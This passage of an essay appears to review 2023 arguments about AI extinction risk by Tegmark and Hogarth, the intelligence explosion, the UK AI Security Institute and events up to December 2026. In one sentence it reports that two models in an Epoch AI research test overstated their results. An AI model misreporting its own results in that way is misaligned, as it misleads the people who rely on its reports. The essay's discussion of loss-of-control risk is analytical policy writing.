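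AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it was still preparing the results. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a newer poll in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 survey, 35% had preferred slower progress. The polls used different samples and questions, so the size of the rise is uncertain. Some prominent individuals give figures close to Tegmark's. Hinton, for example, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

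### Good's intelligence explosion

Tegmark argued that progress would continue after AGI, though many people who accepted that AGI was coming talked as if progress would then stop. He used an argument that I. J. Good published in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Tegmark added that each round of improvement now takes years because people do the work, and that without them it might take weeks or hours.

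Tegmark wrote that the laws of physics allow a lump of matter to do about 10³³ times as much computing as the best technology of 2023. That is about 110 doublings, which would take about 220 years at the Moore's law pace of one every two years. At one doubling a week, they would take about two years, and at one an hour, they would take less than five days.

The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the limit by imagining a computer that turned its entire mass into energy for computing. Nobody is likely to build one, but far fewer doublings would be enough to transform the world. Ten doublings multiply computing power by about 1,000, and would take 20 years at one doubling every two years or ten weeks at one a week.

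All these calculations assume a constant doubling time, but whether it stays constant depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each doubling makes the machine researchers twice as fast. If every doubling needs the same amount of research, the second takes six months and the third three months, so any number of doublings fits into two years. If each needs twice as much research as the last, every doubling takes a year and growth is steady. If each needs three times as much, the second takes a year and a half and the third more than two years, so progress slows. Good gave no reason to expect one of these cases over the others.

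Physical work might also slow AI progress. However fast machines think, chip factories take years to build and experiments take time to run. Tegmark replied that progress need not come from bigger computers. Einstein's brain was better at physics than GPT-4 after training on much less data, and it used only 12 watts, so much better designs must be possible. This argument is convincing, but it doesn't show how long an AGI would take to find those designs, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain's.

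Tegmark also made the starting point sound closer than it was. In his quotation from Good, he explained "ultraintelligent machine" as "what we now call AGI". Good's machine far surpasses the cleverest human at everything, while AGI, by Tegmark's own definition, only has to do most of what people can.

The survey that Tegmark cited on extinction gives less support to his view of how quickly superintelligence would follow AGI. He mentioned a forecasting site whose users expected it within a year. In that survey, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession two years after machines could do every task better and more cheaply. The median answer was 10%, rising to 60% for thirty years after. The researchers were more open to Good's general idea, which the median respondent gave about an even chance of being broadly correct.

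But expert forecasts can change quickly. In the 2022 survey, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that such machines would be possible by 2060; in the 2023 survey, that date was 2047. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that the vast majority of its experts' forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

By late 2026 researchers could test directly whether AI could do AI research. Sceptics doubted it, arguing that a model trained on human work can only recombine what people already know. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran them. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, it used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. The efficiency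 of models on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported a much less impressive result the same month. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already seen the human method.

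The sceptics therefore seem to be wrong about choosing experiments and partly right, for now, about invention. Good's argument requires machines that can do both. A machine that only makes human researchers more efficient would still speed up progress, but the people still involved would limit the pace. Many people in the industry expect this to change. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, states that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

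### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Tegmark listed more than a dozen other dangers of AI, including discrimination, mass surveillance and job losses, and wrote that he supported more work on all of them. He argued that refusing to discuss superintelligence because of these dangers would be like refusing to discuss an approaching asteroid because it distracts from climate change. Hogarth had treated present harms and a future catastrophe as two paths to disaster that both needed attention.

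Tegmark's asteroid comparison assumes that the threat is real, which many of his critics doubt. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it, told Scientific American that vague talk of extinction was a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. Tegmark thought superintelligence was the neglected risk. He complained that present and past presidents of the largest AI society had just published a long list of AI risks without mentioning it, and he suspected that researchers were afraid of losing funding.

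Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more throughout.

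AI researchers also seem able to worry about both. In the 2023 survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% thought the same of worsening economic inequality. But a person can take on a new worry without dropping an old one, while a parliament that spends a month on one bill has a month less for others. Experiments with headlines cannot measure that kind of distraction, the kind that matters most to critics who want new laws on discrimination or labour rights.

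### The asteroid comparison and the Munk Debate

Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth by measuring its position repeatedly and fitting an orbit with equations they all accept. They refine the estimate as they collect more measurements. The scientists in *Don't Look Up* put the chance at 99.78%. Nobody can calculate the risk from superintelligence this way. In the 2022 survey, a quarter of respondents gave the worst outcome no chance at all, while 9% gave it at least 50%. Estimates that far apart suggest that the respondents had no shared method for calculating the risk.

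Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024) makes the simpler objection that being able to imagine something terrible does not mean it will happen. That is true, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Sundin compared asking AI researchers about the dangers of AGI to asking the Wright brothers about the dangers of a jumbo jet. The comparison was reasonable in 2023, when nobody knew how to build AGI, but it is a poor one now that company staff talk about automating their own research.

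Superintelligence also differs from an asteroid in that it will exist only if people build it. In principle, this makes the danger easier to avoid, since people could choose not to build it. In practice, it may be harder to avoid because investors hope to profit from building it.

Tegmark defended his position at a sold-out Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) gives the resolution as "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued for it, against Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun. A week earlier, Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, had reported that LeCun considered the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous".

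LeCun often compares AI safety to aircraft safety, which engineers improved gradually by building planes, testing them and fixing what went wrong. His comparison works if the early failures of advanced AI are small enough to learn from. Tegmark compares advanced AI to an asteroid because he thinks the first serious failure could leave no chance to correct it.

*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 67% of the audience supported the resolution before the debate and 33% opposed it. The side that gains votes wins a Munk Debate, and LeCun and Mitchell gained a few. Munk Debates (2023) reported that 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, while the blog Global Nerdy put the gain at 4%. Tegmark and Bengio therefore lost, although almost two thirds of the audience still sided with them. The resolution gave no probability or date, so a listener who put the risk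 at 1% could reasonably have voted either way.

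## What became of the proposals and predictions, May 2023 to December 2026

On 18 June 2023, the British government announced that Hogarth would chair its new Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are general-purpose AI systems trained on very large amounts of data, like the one behind ChatGPT. According to the government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the group would carry out safety research, help develop international standards and prepare for the first global summit on AI safety that autumn. It had initial funding of £100 million, and Hogarth reported directly to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the technology secretary.

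No source shows that Hogarth's essay got him the job of chairing the taskforce. The government's announcement mentions his annual survey of AI, his start-ups and his visiting professorship at University College London, but not the essay. TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023) says only that the appointment came two months after the essay. *UK foundation model task force expression of interest*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cited the essay as a sign that the new chair took the risk of extinction seriously, not as the reason for his appointment. The essay cannot have inspired the taskforce, because the government had announced its plan for one in March 2023. The officials who chose a chair had probably read the essay, but Hogarth's record would have made him a candidate without it.

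### Hogarth's shareholdings and the critics of the taskforce

Hogarth owned shares in companies he would now be examining. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists four that fell directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in the first three and in Faculty, which was outside the scope. He kept the Stability AI shares but arranged to make no personal gain from them.

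Under the terms of the sales, Hogarth received the shares' price as of June 2023, when he became chair, regardless of their value when he sold them. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion that spring and at $61.5 billion in March 2025, so this condition may have cost him a lot of money. He also worked as chair without pay.

The arrangements for Hogarth's venture capital firm, Plural, were looser. He remained a partner but promised to stay out of its decisions about companies within the taskforce's scope and to keep what he learned in government to himself. Outsiders cannot easily check whether he kept either promise.

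In *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), the campaign group The Citizens called the taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest". It said little about Hogarth's own holdings and focused on his colleagues. Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI, Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal had received millions of dollars from Google, and David Krueger had research grants from effective altruist funders. The group argued that these links explained why the government was worrying about a distant apocalypse instead of the harm AI was already doing.

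The Citizens reasonably asked whether the other members had to follow rules like Hogarth's. But a former job or a research grant is a weaker conflict than a shareholding, and in 2023 few people knew how to test these models without having worked for, or taken money from, somebody in the field. The complaint about a distant apocalypse also doesn't describe the taskforce well, because a month earlier Hogarth had told TIME that it would give priority to near-term risks, such as AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or design dangerous pathogens.

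### From taskforce to AI Security Institute

The taskforce needed access to models before their release. In May 2023 Sunak had persuaded Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to grant it, but nobody had settled what "access" meant. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), British officials asked for the models' weights, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and the companies refused to hand over their most valuable property. The officials dropped the request when they found that they could run their tests through an ordinary chat interface. To address the risk that the companies would watch the tests, the companies agreed not to keep logs of them, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information into the models.

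In November 2023 Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth as chair. By January 2025 its researchers had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch. This was more than any other government had managed. The institute often kept secret both its results and whether the companies had acted on them. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that the tests could find dangers but could not rule them out, and that a purely voluntary system put pressure on the institute to stay on good terms with the companies.

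In his essay, Hogarth had objected to a few private companies making decisions for everyone without democratic oversight. He now chaired a public body that needed the companies' permission to look at their models.

The institute changed its name again in February 2025. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), wrote to a parliamentary committee that "AI Security Institute" better reflected its work on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Hogarth supported the change, and SC Magazine UK's *AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security* quotes him on the institute's focus. The government also said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which confirmed the fears of people who wanted more attention to present harms.

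Hogarth seems to have remained chair of the AI Security Institute. His last term listed by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was due to end on 9 December 2025, but the department last updated that list in February 2025. The institute still named him as chair in November 2026, alongside Jade Leung as vice-chair. She was appointed only that September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute now has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that it also has a new director, Henry de Zoete, and that the government has scrapped its original parent department.

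The UK's AI Security Institute still has no power to stop a model release. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Ros Taylor (2026) asked whether it was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew louder. A month earlier, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said that "testing is good but clearly insufficient", as Ahmed (2026) reports in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*.

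### Hearings, a Cern for AI, mergers and chips

Of Hogarth's other proposals, hearings under oath came closest to happening as he described them. Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, about a month after the essay, though there is no sign that it prompted the invitation. He told the senators that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong", and asked for a new agency to license the most capable models. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months.

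Hogarth had wanted independent experts to cross-examine the companies' leaders. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a fellow witness, briefly did so when he pointed out that Altman had not told the senators what his worst fear was. In July Amodei testified before the same subcommittee alongside Bengio and Stuart Russell. Congress did not create the licensing agency, and Altman changed his mind about it. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing their models would be "disastrous".

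No government has turned the leading companies into a shared laboratory like Cern, though the comparison has been popular. Marcus proposed a Cern for AI safety at the May 2023 hearing, and in February 2025 the European Commission described its plan for very large computing centres as "akin to a CERN for AI". Hogarth wanted a Cern that would take the profit motive out of the most dangerous research and slow it down. The European plan has nearly the opposite purpose, since it is a partnership with private companies meant to help Europe catch up.

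The laboratories did not merge either. A week after Hogarth's essay appeared, Google combined its two main AI groups, DeepMind and Google Brain, but this was a merger within one company, intended to speed up its work. The closest thing to the merger Hogarth had in mind came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and asked Amodei about combining OpenAI with Anthropic. Amodei declined, and Altman was back in charge within days.

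Hogarth had given governments until the end of 2023 to control access to the most advanced chips. In October of that year, the United States tightened its limits on selling AI chips to China, and President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. The export rules did not affect American laboratories, and Biden's order required them only to report such a run, not to ask permission. No known model had yet reached the threshold. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

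### Tegmark's move from a pause to a prohibition

The six months that Tegmark's institute had asked for ended in September 2023 without any leading laboratory adopting the pause. OpenAI came closest, if Altman's testimony about GPT-5 was accurate, but it never promised the kind of pause the letter called for, which was to be public, verifiable and joined by every key actor. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

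On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter and more demanding text, the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would not be lifted until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it.

The pause proposed in the letter would have ended after six months, whereas this ban would last until somebody showed that both conditions had been met. This puts the burden of proof on the companies and answers the objection that six months was too short to solve anything. But the ban has the same legal weakness as Hogarth's Island, since nobody can easily tell before training a model whether it will be superintelligent. The statement also doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists broadly agree.

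More than 800 people had signed by the time it appeared. They included Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak, but also Prince Harry and Meghan, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk did not sign. The list shows that opposition to superintelligence had spread well beyond computer science and was not confined to one party. It is weaker evidence about the size of the danger, since Bannon and Prince Harry have no special knowledge of it.

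The institute kept widening this coalition. In March 2026 it joined American trade unions, Christian organisations and progressive campaigners in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for humans to stay in charge of AI. That September, world leaders at the United Nations talked about restraining the race. In *Statement*, the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre (2026), welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions.

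Tegmark has also become more critical of the companies. In 2023 he believed that their leaders meant well but could not resist the pressure to compete. In November 2026 he and Aguirre signed a statement against Anthropic, as did the psychologist Steven Pinker, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin and others. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Tegmark calls the company "the most guilty of all the AI companies endangering everyone to enrich themselves". Recursive self-improvement means AI that builds better AI, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion.

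The charge is that Anthropic warns the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage. The Future of Life Institute points out that Anthropic said in its stock-market launch filing that its Claude models write over 90% of its code, and that earlier in 2026 the company dropped a promise to pause unsafe development. The dropped promise is more damaging than the filing. Companies have to tell investors about important facts and risks, so the filing is not much evidence of boasting. Tegmark's anger is also hard to reconcile with his earlier view that competitive pressure explained the companies' behaviour. If that was true in 2023, the same pressure explains much of what Anthropic has done since.

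### Did compute grow a hundredfold?

Hogarth expected laboratories to train models in 2024 with up to 100 times the compute of the largest ones in April 2023. The largest was probably GPT-4. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, but Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a hundredfold increase would have meant about 2 × 10²⁷.

No known model came close. Llama 3.1, the largest model Meta released in 2024, took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, or twice as many as GPT-4. Estimates for Grok 3, which xAI trained mostly in 2024 and released in February 2025, range from about 3 to 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or roughly 15 to 25 times GPT-4's total. Hogarth's own trend implied about 22-fold growth and would have given a better forecast.

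A more generous score would compare Grok 3 with the highest figure in his table, 10²⁴, since Grok 3 used several hundred times that much compute. But the table was already out of date when he published it, because GPT-4 had come out a month earlier with about 20 times that figure.

Epoch AI has measured compute growing fivefold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes just under three years, so one that began in April 2023 would end in early 2026. Hogarth's deadline for controlling the chips was therefore at least a year too early, but governments did not use the extra time to control them.

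### Did governments need a catastrophe?

Hogarth also expected that only a catastrophe would wake up the public and governments. His own appointment was early evidence against this. In November 2023, though no catastrophe had occurred, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models at the Bletchley Park summit he had helped prepare. Governments' interest later faded. Trump won the American election in late 2024, and in February 2025 the United States and Britain both refused to sign the declaration of a later summit in Paris.

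Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought attention back in September 2026. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Ahmed reports that the post had 175 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the risk above 10%. Several AI security incidents also occurred in 2026, and OpenAI paused training after some of them, but none was a disaster on the scale Hogarth had in mind.

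Politicians reacted quickly. That month Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told the United Nations that the leading laboratories were a "multiplier of risk". In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which his office published on 30 November, he called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of incidents.

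Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Burnham will need help from the United States and China, the two countries that lead the race. Trump has called talk of AI risk a hoax and fears that slowing American laboratories would help China, and the White House has reportedly urged G20 members to avoid new global rules. But Trump discussed AI with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026 and said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump gave no details, while the Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military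 SI...* (November 2026), neither government put that in writing.

Hogarth was therefore wrong about what it would take to get governments' attention, because a warning from inside the industry was enough to start heads of government talking about losing control of AI. He may still be right about what it would take to make them act, because none of these statements obliges a company to do anything. Before it won the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models. More than two years later, Burnham wants to agree international principles before he turns to a British AI law, as Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

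### Can a company pause alone?

The best test so far of Tegmark's claim that "No player can pause alone" came on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had forced the decision. The company is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

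Taken literally, then, Tegmark was wrong, as the company he had condemned twelve days earlier showed. But he meant that a company gains little safety by stopping while its rivals carry on, and the evidence favours him on that point. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, at most about 7% of the delay's length.

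The estimate comes from a model of AI progress rather than from observation, and nobody could have checked it within a few days of the announcement. A small number is still plausible, because Anthropic's researchers can make up some of the lost time through the smaller experiments that are continuing, and the other laboratories have not stopped. The delay may still be worthwhile for Anthropic's own security, which does not depend on what its rivals do. It is too short to test the prediction, part of the argument about the race, that a company that pauses for longer would lose its customers and researchers.

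On the day of Amodei's announcement, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up. Altman, who did not agree to the six-month pause in 2023, now accepts the case for laboratories acting together. But his proposal would let the companies build superintelligence in stages, whereas Tegmark wants them not to build it until scientists and the public agree.
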